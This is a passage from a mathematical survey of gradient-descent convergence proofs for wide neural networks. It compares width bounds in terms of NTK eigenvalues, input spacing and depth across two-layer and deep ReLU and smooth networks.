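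Du and colleagues ran experiments with 1,000 random inputs on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. For such data λ₀ is about ¼, so n⁶/λ₀⁴ is about 3 × 10²⁰, even without the constant and the factor for δ. No computer could store a network that wide, so the tests used much narrower ones. Over 100 steps of gradient descent, the wider networks learned faster, a smaller share of their neurons switched, and the neuron that moved farthest stayed closer to its start. The experiments support the mechanism in the proof, but they don't show that the sixth power is necessary.

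The required width also depends on the scale of the starting weights. If every starting weight is multiplied by s < 1, the neurons start closer to the planes where they switch on or off. Arora, Du and colleagues note that the required width then grows by a factor of 1/s². Chizat and colleagues' test for lazy training also suggests that smaller starting weights require a wider network.

### Finite steps and training both layers

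Unlike gradient flow, a step of gradient descent can jump over a switching plane, so Du and colleagues split the neurons into two groups for each input. Neurons that start farther than R from the input's plane never switch, and their effect on the output is exactly the one in the error equation. The others might switch at any step, but they are few, so the proof treats their whole contribution as a disturbance.

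The step size η must be at most of order λ₀/n², because a step can change the outputs by a vector of squared length up to η²n²‖e‖², which has to stay below the guaranteed decrease of order ηλ₀‖e‖². At the largest allowed step size, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of (n²/λ₀²)·log(1/ε) steps. This limit on the step size is also pessimistic. The eigenvalues of H add up to n/2, so none is larger than that, and a linear model with this kernel would allow a step size of 2/n.

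If the output weights are also trained, the kernel gains a second matrix, built from the gradients with respect to the aₖ. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only speed up training, and the proof can leave it out. But the first matrix now contains aₖ², so the output weights must also stay close to +1 or −1. Their speed depends on how large wₖ·xᵢ can be, and the largest of these mn normally distributed values grows like √log(mn). This adds the extra logarithm to the theorem for training both layers.

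### Comparison with the linear proof

Du and Hu follow the same plan for deep linear networks, but almost every step depends on different properties of the data.

| Step | Deep linear network | Two-layer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to control | r artificial examples, d_out outputs each | all n examples |
| Kernel in the ideal case | (L/d_out)·XᵀX ⊗ I | H |
| Source of the smallest eigenvalue | smallest nonzero singular value of the data | λ₀, which depends on the angles between inputs |
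| Start close to the ideal case | products of layers preserve lengths | each kernel entry is an average over neurons |
| Movement | each matrix moves at most R, whatever the width | each neuron moves by order 1/√m |
| Cause of changes in the kernel | small changes multiply through L layers | neurons switch on or off |
| Main term of the width | L·r·κ³·d_out | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) |

In both proofs, extra width reduces the relative change in the weights. The large difference in the final widths comes mainly from the first row.

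In a linear network, the outputs on r independent examples determine the outputs on all the others, so r artificial examples are enough. The ReLU network allows no similar reduction, because every additional input that is not parallel to an earlier one has its own switching plane, which makes its gradient independent of all the others. The network can therefore fit any label for that input, but the proof must keep one more eigenvalue away from zero.

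The difference can be large when the inputs lie on a circle. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced around a circle in the plane, with n odd so that no two are opposite. The data have rank 2 and κ = 1 for every n, so adding inputs doesn't increase the width required of a linear network unless the best linear map changes. For the ReLU network, all n eigenvalues of H are positive, but the smallest, λ₀, is close to 1/(4n) for large n. With 101 inputs, it is 0.0025. n⁶/λ₀⁴ is then about 256n¹⁰, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies the required width by about a thousand, compared with 64 if λ₀ stayed fixed.

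Du and Hu's theorem guarantees convergence only to the loss of the best linear map, whereas the theorem for ReLU networks guarantees convergence to zero loss. If the 101 labels are random signs, the best linear map's loss is only about 2% lower than that of a network that always outputs zero.

The width must grow somewhat with n if the labels are arbitrary. The first layer has md weights, so K has rank at most md and can be invertible only if m ≥ n/d. Du and colleagues cite a result by Daniel Soudry and Yair Carmon that if md ≥ n, the training error is zero at every differentiable local minimum. One neuron satisfies that condition for the 1,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, but a kernel-based proof requires the kernel's eigenvalues to be well above zero.

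### How λ₀ depends on the spacing of the inputs

Cauchy interlacing implies that λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of H, is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the 2 × 2 block for any pair of inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) applies this to the closest pair for a related kernel. For H, the same argument gives λ₀ ≤ θ/(2π) + θ²/4, where θ is the smallest angle between any two inputs. A single pair of near-duplicates therefore makes λ₀ close to zero, however well spread the other inputs are. Marreddy and Liu show that such a pair produces an eigenvalue of order θ in the full matrix, and they expect more close pairs to produce more small eigenvalues.

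Lower bounds are harder to prove, because many inputs can interact. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) proves one for networks that train both layers. Let s be the smallest distance from one input to another or to the other's opposite. If the network is wide enough, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least of order s²/d³, up to logarithms, and at most of the order of the smallest distance between two inputs. The theorem covers any inputs on a sphere in at least three dimensions. The lower bound scales with the square of a distance, while the upper bound scales with the distance itself. A gap of this kind matters a great deal because Du and colleagues' width contains the fourth power of 1/λ₀.

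Among n inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, there are about n²/2 pairs, and the chance that a given pair lies within a small distance s is of order s^(d−1). The closest pair is therefore typically at a distance of order n^(−2/(d−1)), which shrinks as n grows. Karhadkar and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue for such inputs lies between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)).

In three dimensions, λ₀ falls at least as fast as 1/n, so n⁶/λ₀⁴ grows at least as fast as n¹⁰. In 784 dimensions the same calculation gives n^6.01, so crowding barely matters. Karhadkar and colleagues find that the eigenvalue stays roughly constant only if the dimension grows at least as fast as log n. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proves matching upper and lower bounds for deep ReLU networks when the data are random and well spread in this sense. But if the dimension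 is fixed, as when someone collects more images of the same size, the inputs eventually crowd together. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out that this crowding drives the smallest eigenvalue towards zero for any fixed depth.

### Labels that avoid the slowest direction

Real datasets contain many similar inputs, so the guaranteed speed is often far below the actual speed. Marreddy and Liu trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed almost flat while the actual loss fell quickly.

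The case of two inputs explains the difference. The slow direction is (1, −1), so it matters only if the two labels differ. If similar inputs have similar labels, differing by order θ, the squared component of the labels in this direction is only of order θ². Marreddy and Liu found the corresponding pattern in experiments, where for most of the spectrum the squared component of the labels along each eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue.

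Arora, Du and colleagues had already shown how the labels affect training speed. With small starting weights and a very wide network, the loss after k steps is close to ½‖(I − ηH)ᵏy‖², where y is the vector of labels. They trained networks on two classes from CIFAR-10 and two from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues, and the networks fitted them faster than they fitted random labels. Labels chosen to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue were the worst case, which a guarantee for arbitrary labels must cover.

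Favourable labels have so far improved the guaranteed training speed more than the required width. Marreddy and Liu prove a bound on the loss that uses all the eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel and closely matches their training curves, but the width their theorem requires still depends on the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. For a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, this width grows as the tenth power of 1/λ_min, compared with the fourth power of 1/λ₀ in Du and colleagues' theorem.

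## Two-layer networks: lowering the requirement from the sixth power

Later theorems lower the required width of a two-layer network from order n⁶ to as little as n/d, which is about the smallest width that can fit arbitrary labels. Each reduction has a drawback, such as requiring special data, a smooth activation function, or an assumption about how training proceeds, or scaling up the outputs so far that training becomes lazy. Some theorems bound the width m and others bound the number of weights, which is about md, so two results with the same power of n can differ by a factor of d.

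### The fewest weights that can fit arbitrary labels

Each setting of a network's p weights gives a list of n outputs, one for each training example. If the activation function is smooth or a ReLU and p is less than n, these lists form a set of at most p dimensions in an n-dimensional space. With two weights and three examples, for instance, the set is at most a surface in three-dimensional space. Almost every list of n labels lies outside this set, and the network can't fit those labels exactly. A two-layer network with d inputs and m hidden neurons has m(d + 1) weights, so it needs a width of at least n/(d + 1) to fit them. With 10,000 examples and 100 inputs, that is 100 neurons. The rank of the tangent kernel gave nearly the same limit in the previous section, but this argument applies to any training method.

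The count limits only exact fitting. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, point out that with a saw-like activation function, a fixed number of neurons can fit any number of generic examples to any chosen accuracy. For example, as w varies over very large values, the outputs sin(wx) of a single sine neuron on n generic inputs come close to every list of n numbers between −1 and 1. Such a fit is fragile, since a tiny change in the input changes the output completely. Montanari and Zhong recover a limit on what a network can memorise by bounding the size of its weights.

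### Bad local minima in small networks

Even if some weights fit the labels perfectly, gradient descent may not find them. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of k ReLU neurons. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a target network of the same kind with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, so a perfect fit exists. Their computer-assisted proof shows that for k from 6 to 20, the loss can have local minima above the global one, which never happens in a deep linear network with squared loss. When the inputs have many dimensions, nearly all target networks of these sizes lead to such minima.

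In their experiments, training ended in such minima quite often, and more often as the networks grew. Making the trained network slightly wider than the target appeared to reduce these minima drastically. Width here is relative to the target network, since the loss averages over all Gaussian inputs. The result therefore supports the need for some extra width but doesn't show how it should grow with n.

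### ReLU networks: n⁴ in general, n² for special data

*Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Song and Yang, 2019) keeps the network, starting weights and overall proof of Du and colleagues but replaces the loosest estimates with tighter ones. Its theorem requires a width of order n⁴/λ₀⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and still applies only to training the first layer.

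Song and Yang lower the power of n by bounding the change in the kernel's eigenvalues by the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its entries, instead of the sum of the absolute changes. This makes the bound n times smaller, so each neuron can move a distance of order λ₀/n, instead of λ₀/n², while the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is still guaranteed to stay away from zero. The required width depends on the inverse square of this distance, so it falls from order n⁶ to order n⁴.

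Song and Yang also improve the dependence on the failure probability δ, replacing 1/δ³ with about log³(n/δ). Since the neurons start independently, the number that can switch is very unlikely to be far above its average, and they use this in place of Markov's inequality. With 1,000 examples, reducing δ from 10% to 1% only about doubles the required width.

To reach n², Song and Yang need two further properties of the data. Let α be the farthest that the kernel of a single neuron can be from the average kernel H, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the difference in absolute value. Let θ be a number such that no two inputs have an inner product larger than θ/√n in absolute value. The required width is then of order

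n²·α·(α + θ²)/λ₀⁴,

again up to logarithms. A small α helps because the original proof bounds each neuron's speed as if all n errors pushed it in the same direction. A small θ helps because a switching neuron changes an off-diagonal entry of the kernel only in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs. The paper also uses a matrix Chernoff bound, which treats the starting kernel as an average of m independent random matrices, one per neuron, and controls its eigenvalues directly instead of entry by entry.

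Both α and θ² can be as large as n, in which case the bound is n⁴ again. For random inputs on a sphere, with at least as many examples as dimensions, both are about n/d up to logarithmic factors, so the required width is about n⁴/d². The bound is therefore quadratic only when the inputs have roughly as many dimensions as there are examples.

### Smooth activations and the square root of the number of weights

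A smooth activation function removes the problem of switching neurons. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, fix the output weights, half of them positive and half negative, and train only the first layer. For random inputs on a sphere and the softplus activation log(1 + eᶻ), which rounds off the corner of the ReLU, they require

√(md) ≥ C·n.

The number of weights must therefore be of order n², and the width of order n²/d.

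To see where this comes from, suppose the labels have size about 1, so that the output weights are about ±1/√m. Let μ be the smallest singular value of J, the matrix of the outputs' gradients, so that the smallest eigenvalue of K is μ². Under gradient flow the weights move at speed ‖Jᵀe‖, while the error vector's length falls at speed ‖Jᵀe‖²/‖e‖. Each unit of distance the weights travel therefore reduces the error by at least μ, so the whole path is at most ‖e(0)‖/μ long. For random inputs μ is roughly constant, so the path has length of order √n.

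Moving the weights by one unit changes J by at most a constant times ‖X‖/√m, where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the data and is of order √(n/d). Over the whole path, J changes by at most order

√n·√(n/d)/√m = n/√(md).

This has to stay below μ, which gives the condition on √(md).

The theorem for general data replaces the assumption of random inputs with a condition on the matrix with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)². Squaring the inner products makes different inputs look less alike. For two unit-length inputs with inner product 0.8, it raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.2 to 0.36. The rank of the squared matrix is at most d(d + 1)/2, so the theorem for random inputs requires n to be at most a constant times d². Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that higher powers can replace the squares when there are more examples.

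Their guaranteed training time is also much shorter, of order (n/d)·log(1/ε) steps. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, n/d is 100, whereas the factor n²/λ₀² in Du and colleagues' theorem is at least 100 million. The result extends to training on one random example at a time, where the required number of weights grows with the inverse square of the probability that the weights move too far from their starting values. Zou and colleagues' proof for linear residual networks instead needed the width to increase by a factor of n².

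For ReLU networks with random inputs, they require √(md) to be of order n²/d, which means order n⁴/d² weights, or a width of order n⁴/d³. Song and Yang's bound for the same kind of data is a width of order n⁴/d², which is larger by a factor of d.

These powers of n look small partly because random inputs keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue away from zero. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also give a ReLU bound with width of order n⁹‖X‖⁶/s⁴, where s is the smallest distance from one input to another or to the other's negative. Since ‖X‖² lies between 1 and n, this width is between order n⁹ and n¹² for fixed s. They obtain it from the crude estimate that the eigenvalue is at least of order s/n², which would turn the earlier n⁶/λ₀⁴ into the larger n¹⁴/s⁴. They believe that the eigenvalue is at least of order s/n, which would lower their width to n⁵‖X‖⁶/s⁴.

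### Training both layers

Practitioners normally train the output weights too. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, prove convergence for this case with a smooth activation function and about n^(3/2) weights. Their proof rests on a general condition for any model with squared loss:

h₀ ≤ C·μ⁶/(β²ν²).

Here h₀ is the sum of the squared errors at the start of training, and μ and ν are the smallest and largest singular values of J at that point. The smoothness constant β is the most that J can change when the weights move by one unit.

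The condition keeps the weights within a distance μ/(2β) of their initial values. Within that distance, J changes by less than μ/2, so its smallest singular value stays above μ/2. The length of the path is at most a constant times ν√h₀/μ², which is the bound (√Λ/λ)‖e(0)‖ from the first section in different notation. Requiring this bound to be less than μ/(2β) and squaring both sides gives the condition. It is easier to meet when the initial error is small, J is well conditioned, and J changes slowly.

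In the example w₁w₂ with target 1, starting from (a, 0), both μ and ν equal a, while β and h₀ are 1. The condition becomes 1 ≤ C·a⁴, so it holds for large starting weights, which also made training lazy. Whenever μ = ν, the condition requires the value in Chizat and colleagues' test to be below a constant.

For a two-layer network and random data, the estimates are as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

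| Quantity | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| μ² | m | the output layer's gradients are the m hidden activations |
| ν² | mn | these activations have a nonzero average, which all examples share |
| β² | n/d | largest squared singular value of the data |
| h₀ | n/d | size of the random starting outputs |

Putting them into the condition gives m² ≥ n³/d². The network therefore needs n^(3/2) weights, or a width of n^(3/2)/d.

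The estimate for β assumes that the output weights stay bounded throughout training, which the starting weights alone don't guarantee. In the supplement, Song and colleagues drop this assumption. The output weights can then grow to order n/√(md), which increases β by the same factor, and the condition becomes m³ ≥ n⁵/d³, or n^(5/3) weights instead of n^(3/2). Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) point out the difference in a footnote to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a paper on training with added noise. Their main text gives n^(5/3) as the width, but in the supplement it is the number of weights.

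The theorem also assumes that the squared labels add up to at most 1, so labels of ±1 must first be divided by √n. Without this rescaling, h₀ would be of order n, and the same condition would require about n^(3/2)·√d weights. The proof bounds μ using only the output layer, where m hidden activations can't give n independent gradients unless m ≥ n. The width therefore can't fall below n, even when the inputs have more than √n dimensions and the formula n^(3/2)/d would allow a smaller width.

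The method can probably give a power lower than 3/2. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's path bound, ‖e(0)‖/μ, doesn't contain ν, which is about √n times μ here.

Song and colleagues suggest that their starting weights may avoid lazy training if the output weights are large compared with the first-layer weights. They trained networks on MNIST images, using another trained network's outputs as labels. The networks reached zero training error at every ratio they tried, and the test error fell as the output weights became relatively larger. But they don't prove that this training avoids being lazy, and their guarantee makes non-lazy training unlikely in the cases it covers, because the proof keeps J within μ/2 of its starting value, while the size of J is ν. With 10,000 examples, the estimates above limit the relative change in J to about 0.5%.

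### Random inputs: width n/d with a large output scale

Montanari and Zhong lower the required width to about the point where the trained weights outnumber the training examples. They study the linear approximation of a two-layer network around its random start, with only the first layer trained. The inputs are random points on a sphere, and n can be as large as any fixed power of d. They prove that the starting kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant once md, the number of trained weights, exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. The linear approximation can then fit any labels, and gradient descent finds the fit because the problem is ordinary least squares. For a ReLU and n well below d², the eigenvalue is close to ¼.

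The constant comes from the activation function's high-degree terms, which add high powers of the inputs' normalised inner products to the kernel. These powers are tiny for pairs of different random inputs but equal 1 on the diagonal, so they act like a multiple of the identity matrix. The rest of the proof shows that a kernel built from about n/d neurons is close to the infinite-width kernel, whereas Du and colleagues' entry-by-entry argument needed about n² neurons. In simulations with d = 20, the smallest eigenvalue became positive almost exactly when md passed n.

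The network itself follows this linear approximation only if its weights have a suitable scale. Song and colleagues' condition shows what this requires for a smooth activation function. If the neurons start in pairs that cancel, so that the initial output is zero, then multiplying the output by γ also multiplies μ, ν and β by γ and leaves h₀ unchanged. The right-hand side of the condition grows as γ², so a large enough γ satisfies it at any width where μ is positive.

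Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's estimates give a relative change in J of order n/(γ√(md)). When md ≈ n, a multiplier γ of order √n is enough, so about 100 for 10,000 examples. As in linear residual networks, the large multiplier replaces extra width but makes training lazier.

The next table applies the bounds to 10,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions, leaving out constants, logarithms and λ₀.

| Result | Activation | Layers trained | Width | Number of weights | Width in the example |
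|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | first | n⁶ | n⁶d | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang, general data | ReLU | first | n⁴ | n⁴d | 10¹⁶ |
| Song and Yang, random inputs | ReLU | first | n⁴/d² | n⁴/d | 10¹² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | first | n⁴/d³ | n⁴/d² | 10¹⁰ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth | first | n²/d | n² | 1,000,000 |
| Song and colleagues | smooth | both | n^(5/3)/d | n^(5/3) | 46,000 |
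| Song and colleagues, bounded output weights | smooth | both | n^(3/2)/d | n^(3/2) | 10,000 |
| Montanari and Zhong, linear approximation | ReLU or smooth | first | n/d | n | 100 |

Song and Yang ask whether a width of about n is enough for ReLU networks, and whether about n weights are enough, apart from factors that depend on the data. They credit both open problems to Yin Tat Lee. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, gradient descent seemed to fit the data perfectly once the number of weights exceeded n by a constant factor.

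## Deep nonlinear networks: from every layer wide to one wide layer

In a deep nonlinear network, a change in one layer alters the signals that every later layer receives, so the tangent kernel is harder to control than in a two-layer network. The first guarantees for such networks, from 2018 and 2019, required every hidden layer to be wide, with between n⁴ and n²⁴ neurons per layer. Later proofs need only one wide layer, which can have as few as n neurons if training starts from specially chosen weights. For random data, about √n neurons per layer can keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue away from zero at the start of training. All these results use the squared loss and keep the weights near their starting values.

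### Smooth activations: n⁴ neurons in every layer

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the n⁶ theorem for two-layer networks to any depth. They train every layer from Gaussian weights and assume a smooth activation function such as softplus. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel for the last hidden layer's weights. The other layers' kernels have no negative eigenvalues, so the proof can leave them out. The main term of the required width is

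2^O(L)·n⁴/λ⁴.

The power of n is easiest to see with one hidden layer. As in the ReLU proof, each neuron moves by about n/(λ√m). With a smooth activation, each kernel entry changes by about the same amount, so each eigenvalue changes by at most n times as much, or n²/(λ√m). This stays below λ if m is at least n⁴/λ⁴. In a deeper network, the proof bounds the average movement in each layer because it can't bound the movement of every neuron.

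The exponential factor comes from errors that grow with depth. At finite width, the first layer's kernel differs slightly from its infinite-width limit, and each further layer can multiply the difference by a constant. If the constant is 2, sixteen further layers multiply it by about 65,000. In a residual network, each layer adds only a small correction to its input:

x ← x + (c/(L√m))·φ(Wx).

Each layer then multiplies the error by at most about 1 + 1/L, up to constants, and sixteen such factors multiply to only 2.6.

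For these residual networks, the main term in the theorem's width bound is n⁴/(λ⁴L⁶). Here λ contains a factor of 1/L², because the corrections are small and so are the gradients of their weights. Taking this factor out of λ gives a width of order n⁴L², which grows with depth despite the L⁶ in the original denominator. Du and colleagues also quote their result in this form. The same substitution gives a training time of order n²L²·log(1/ε) steps, although their comparison with other work lists only n²·log(1/ε).

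Du and colleagues present the change from exponential to polynomial dependence on depth as an advantage of residual connections, but it seems to come from the proof rather than from the networks. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) dispute the advantage for ReLU networks in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, where their own bounds are polynomial in depth with or without residual connections. Du and colleagues also concede in a footnote that plain networks may avoid the exponential factor with a suitable activation and carefully chosen starting weights.

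Allen-Zhu and colleagues also object that nobody knew how large λ was. It depends on both the depth and the data, and Du and colleagues had proved only that it is positive when the data are not degenerate.

### ReLU networks: n²⁴ neurons in every layer

In place of λ, Allen-Zhu and colleagues use the smallest distance s between any two inputs. The inputs have length 1 and share the same last coordinate, so no two of them are opposite. Gradient descent trains the hidden layers, while the input and output layers stay fixed. The theorem itself promises only that some polynomial width is enough, but the proof uses

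m ≥ C·n²⁴·L¹²·d_out/s⁸,

up to logarithms. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to lower these powers and attribute most of them to the ReLU's lack of smoothness.

To avoid an exponential factor in L, they first bound how much a product of random layers can stretch a vector. A single layer can stretch some directions by a factor of about 2, and multiplying these worst cases would give 2^L, so they split the vector into about L pieces, each with m/L nonzero entries. With high probability, the whole product stretches no such piece by more than a factor of 2, and adding the pieces gives a factor of order √L. Du and Hu's proof for linear networks has the same √L factor.

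The rest of the proof relies on two properties of the loss near the starting weights.

#### A lower bound on the gradient

Close to the start, the squared length of the gradient is at least of order

(s·m/(d_out·n²)) × loss.

The gradient therefore can't vanish while the loss is positive, so this region contains no saddle points or bad local minima. The bound gives the same guarantee as a positive smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel.

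Each neuron's gradient is a sum over n examples, whose contributions might cancel. To handle this, the proof uses the example with the largest error and the neurons in the last hidden layer that are close to switching on or off for that example but not for any other. These make up about a fraction s/n of the layer. A tiny random shift in such a neuron's weights can add or remove the chosen example's contribution while leaving the others unchanged. The sum can't be close to zero both with and without that contribution, so many of these neurons have a large gradient. The largest squared error is at least 1/n of the total, which gives the other factor of 1/n.

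#### Semi-smoothness

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a step will lower the loss, because the gradient may change along the way. For a smooth function, the error in the linear prediction of the loss is at most proportional to the squared length of the step. ReLU networks don't satisfy this condition, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker one, which they call semi-smoothness. If the weights stay within a distance ω of their start, a step Δ changes the loss by at most

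(linear prediction) + A·ω^(1/3)·√loss·‖Δ‖ + B·‖Δ‖²,

where A is of order L²√(nm/d_out) and B of order nL²m/d_out, up to logarithms. The middle term accounts for neurons that switch. It's proportional to the length of the step, so smaller steps don't make it negligible beside the linear prediction. It becomes small only if ω is small, which requires a wide network.

The cube root comes from the worst case, in which the movement is concentrated in the neurons closest to switching. A neuron's input has a typical size of 1/√m, so about mτ√m neurons start within a distance τ of switching. If the inputs to a layer's neurons change by a vector of length ω, at most ω²/τ² of them can change by more than τ. The sum of these two counts limits how many neurons might switch. It is smallest when τ is about ω^(2/3)/√m, which gives about mω^(2/3) neurons. Their effect on the gradient grows with the square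 root of their number, and so with ω^(1/3). In the two-layer proof, each neuron's movement had its own limit, which ruled out this concentration and made the number of switches proportional to the distance.

#### Where the 24th power comes from

A step lowers the loss if the middle term is smaller than the decrease that the gradient bound guarantees. This requires ω^(1/3) to be at most of order s/(n³L²). Cubing triples the exponents, so ω can be at most of order s³/(n⁹L⁶). The weights travel at most about n³√d_out/(s√m) in total, which is below the limit on ω if √m is at least of order n¹²L⁶√d_out/s⁴. Squaring this doubles the exponents and gives the required width.

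Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, keep the network and the semi-smoothness bound but lower the requirement to n⁸L¹²·d_out/s⁴. They collect neurons that are close to switching for each of the n examples, not just for the one with the largest error, which makes the gradient bound n times stronger. (The formulas in both papers contain n², but Zou and Gu's loss is an average over the examples rather than a sum.)

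Zou and Gu also bound the length of the training path more tightly by using the fact that a large gradient lowers the loss quickly, much as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi did for two layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues multiply the largest possible step by the number of steps, as if gradients could be large while progress was slow.

| Up to constants, logarithms and d_out | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Zou and Gu |
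|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | n³/(s√m) | n/√(sm) |
| Distance the proof allows | s³/(n⁹L⁶) | s^(3/2)/(n³L⁶) |
| Required width | n²⁴L¹²/s⁸ | n⁸L¹²/s⁴ |
| Steps to reach loss ε | (n⁶L²/s²)·log(1/ε) | (n²L²/s)·log(1/ε) |

For training on random batches of b examples, Zou and Gu's width rises to n¹⁷L¹²·d_out/(b⁴s⁸), because the weights may travel farther.

The properties behind these proofs seem to hold in more cases than the theorems cover. Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around six points on the training path of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The gradient was large enough at these points, and following it lowered the loss, although practical training often moves the weights farther than the theory allows.

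### Why papers quote different exponents

Later papers often quote these results with different exponents. Du and colleagues give the width required by Allen-Zhu and colleagues as n³⁰L³⁰·log²(1/ε). The logarithm would make the required width depend on the target loss ε, as in Li and Liang's two-layer result. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that their first version included it for simplicity and that removing it meant changing half a line of the proof. The 30th powers presumably come from that version too.

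Later papers also report the dependence on the distance s inconsistently. Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, list n²⁴L¹²/s⁴ in their comparison, but the original proof has s⁸. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, omits s and gives n⁸ times a polynomial in L for both ReLU results.

Leaving out s can hide several powers of n. If the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, s is of order 1/n, so the two bounds become n³²L¹² and n¹²L¹². Leaving out s can also hide powers of L. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that s is at most of order 1/L. Even if the inputs are farther apart, the formula has to use this smaller value, so their requirement is never below order n²⁴L²⁰.

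Comparing a width bound stated in λ₀ with one stated in s can also be misleading. With Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's crude estimate of λ₀, the n⁶ theorem's bound becomes n¹⁴/s⁴, which is much larger than Zou and Gu's n⁸/s⁴. But for random inputs in many dimensions, λ₀ and s are both roughly constant, so the n⁶ theorem gives the smaller bound, n⁶ rather than n⁸.

### Why one full-rank feature matrix is enough

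The feature matrix F of a hidden layer contains the layer's outputs, with one row for each of the n training examples and one column for each neuron. If F belongs to the last hidden layer and the network has one output, the gradient for the output weights is Fᵀe, where e is again the vector of errors. The gradient's length is at least σ‖e‖, where σ is the nth largest singular value of F. If F has rank n, σ is positive, and the gradient can be zero only when every error is zero.

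For example, suppose two neurons output (2, 1) on one example and (1, 2) on another. Errors of 1 and −1 on these examples then give a gradient of (1, −1) for the output weights, so training can correct them. If the neurons output (1, 1) on both examples, the same errors would give a gradient of zero, and no change in the output weights could separate the two predictions.

The output weights contribute FFᵀ to the tangent kernel K, and the other layers add positive semidefinite terms, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least σ². A proof therefore only needs to show that F keeps its full rank during training. This requires a layer with at least n neurons, because the rank of F can't exceed its number of columns, but the other layers can be narrow. Proofs based on the infinite-width kernel don't allow narrow layers, because K has no fixed limit if one of the layers stays narrow.

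### A wide first layer followed by a pyramid

Nguyen and Mondelli put the n neurons in the first hidden layer. The next layer's weights then fit the data, using errors passed back from the output. Two assumptions ensure that no part of the error is lost on the way. One is that the widths never increase from the second hidden layer on, so the network is shaped like a pyramid. A full-rank matrix from a wider layer to a narrower one passes every error direction back, whereas a matrix from a narrower layer to a wider one must lose some.

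The slope of the activation function must also stay between some γ > 0 and 1. This excludes the ReLU, whose slope can be zero, but allows smoothed versions of the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of removing them. At the start, the smallest eigenvalue of K is then at least

σ²·γ^(2(L−2))·σ_min(W₃)²⋯σ_min(W_L)²,

where σ is now the smallest singular value of the first layer's feature matrix.

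#### Width n from a special start

With exactly n neurons in the first layer, the guarantee requires special starting weights. The first layer can have ordinary Gaussian weights, as long as its feature matrix has full rank. The second layer starts at or very near zero, and the later layers start with large weights, such as large multiples of the identity.

The initial output is then zero or close to it, and the large later weights replace extra width, as in the linear residual networks of Zou and colleagues. The required size of these weights depends strongly on depth because the condition contains the factor (γ⁴/3)·(6/γ²)^L, which is about 166,000 for five layers and γ = 0.5.

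#### Width n² from a standard start

LeCun initialisation draws each weight with variance 1 divided by the layer's input width. From this start, Nguyen and Mondelli require a first layer of width

2^O(L)·n²/λ*²,

where λ* is the smallest eigenvalue of the average Gram matrix of one neuron's outputs. This is the main term when the inputs have length √d, the labels are bounded, and n is at least d.

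The square comes from comparing two quantities. With m neurons in the first layer, σ² is at least mλ*/4. The proof requires it to exceed the product of three sizes, up to a factor exponential in L:

- the data, with a Frobenius norm of √(nd);
- the initial error, of order √n;
- the first weight matrix, whose largest singular value is of order √(m/d).

The product is n√m, so mλ* has to exceed n√m, which gives m ≥ n²/λ*².

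For random inputs, Nguyen and Mondelli prove that λ* stays above a constant as long as n is at most a fixed power of d. The pyramid must also be slightly steeper than before, with each later layer at least 2% narrower than the previous one. The training time is of order n^(3/2)/λ*·log(1/ε), again with a factor exponential in L.

### A wide last hidden layer for ReLU networks

Nguyen moves the wide layer to directly before the output weights. The errors then don't have to pass back through any other layer to reach it, so the activation can be a ReLU and the other layers need not form a pyramid.

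The proof also avoids counting the neurons that switch. Switching makes the slope of a neuron's ReLU jump, but the neuron's output still changes by no more than its input does, so the feature matrix F changes gradually. The proof needs only to show that F moves by less than σ/2, which keeps its smallest singular value above σ/2. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, like Zou and Gu, keep the output weights fixed, so they must use the gradients of the hidden layers, which contain the slopes.

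How many neurons the last hidden layer needs depends on the start:

- **n neurons** are enough if the output weights start at zero and the hidden weights are large. Multiplying all the hidden weights by β multiplies σ² by β^(2(L−1)). In the condition that limits how far the weights move, the other side grows only like β^(L−1), so a large enough β always satisfies it.
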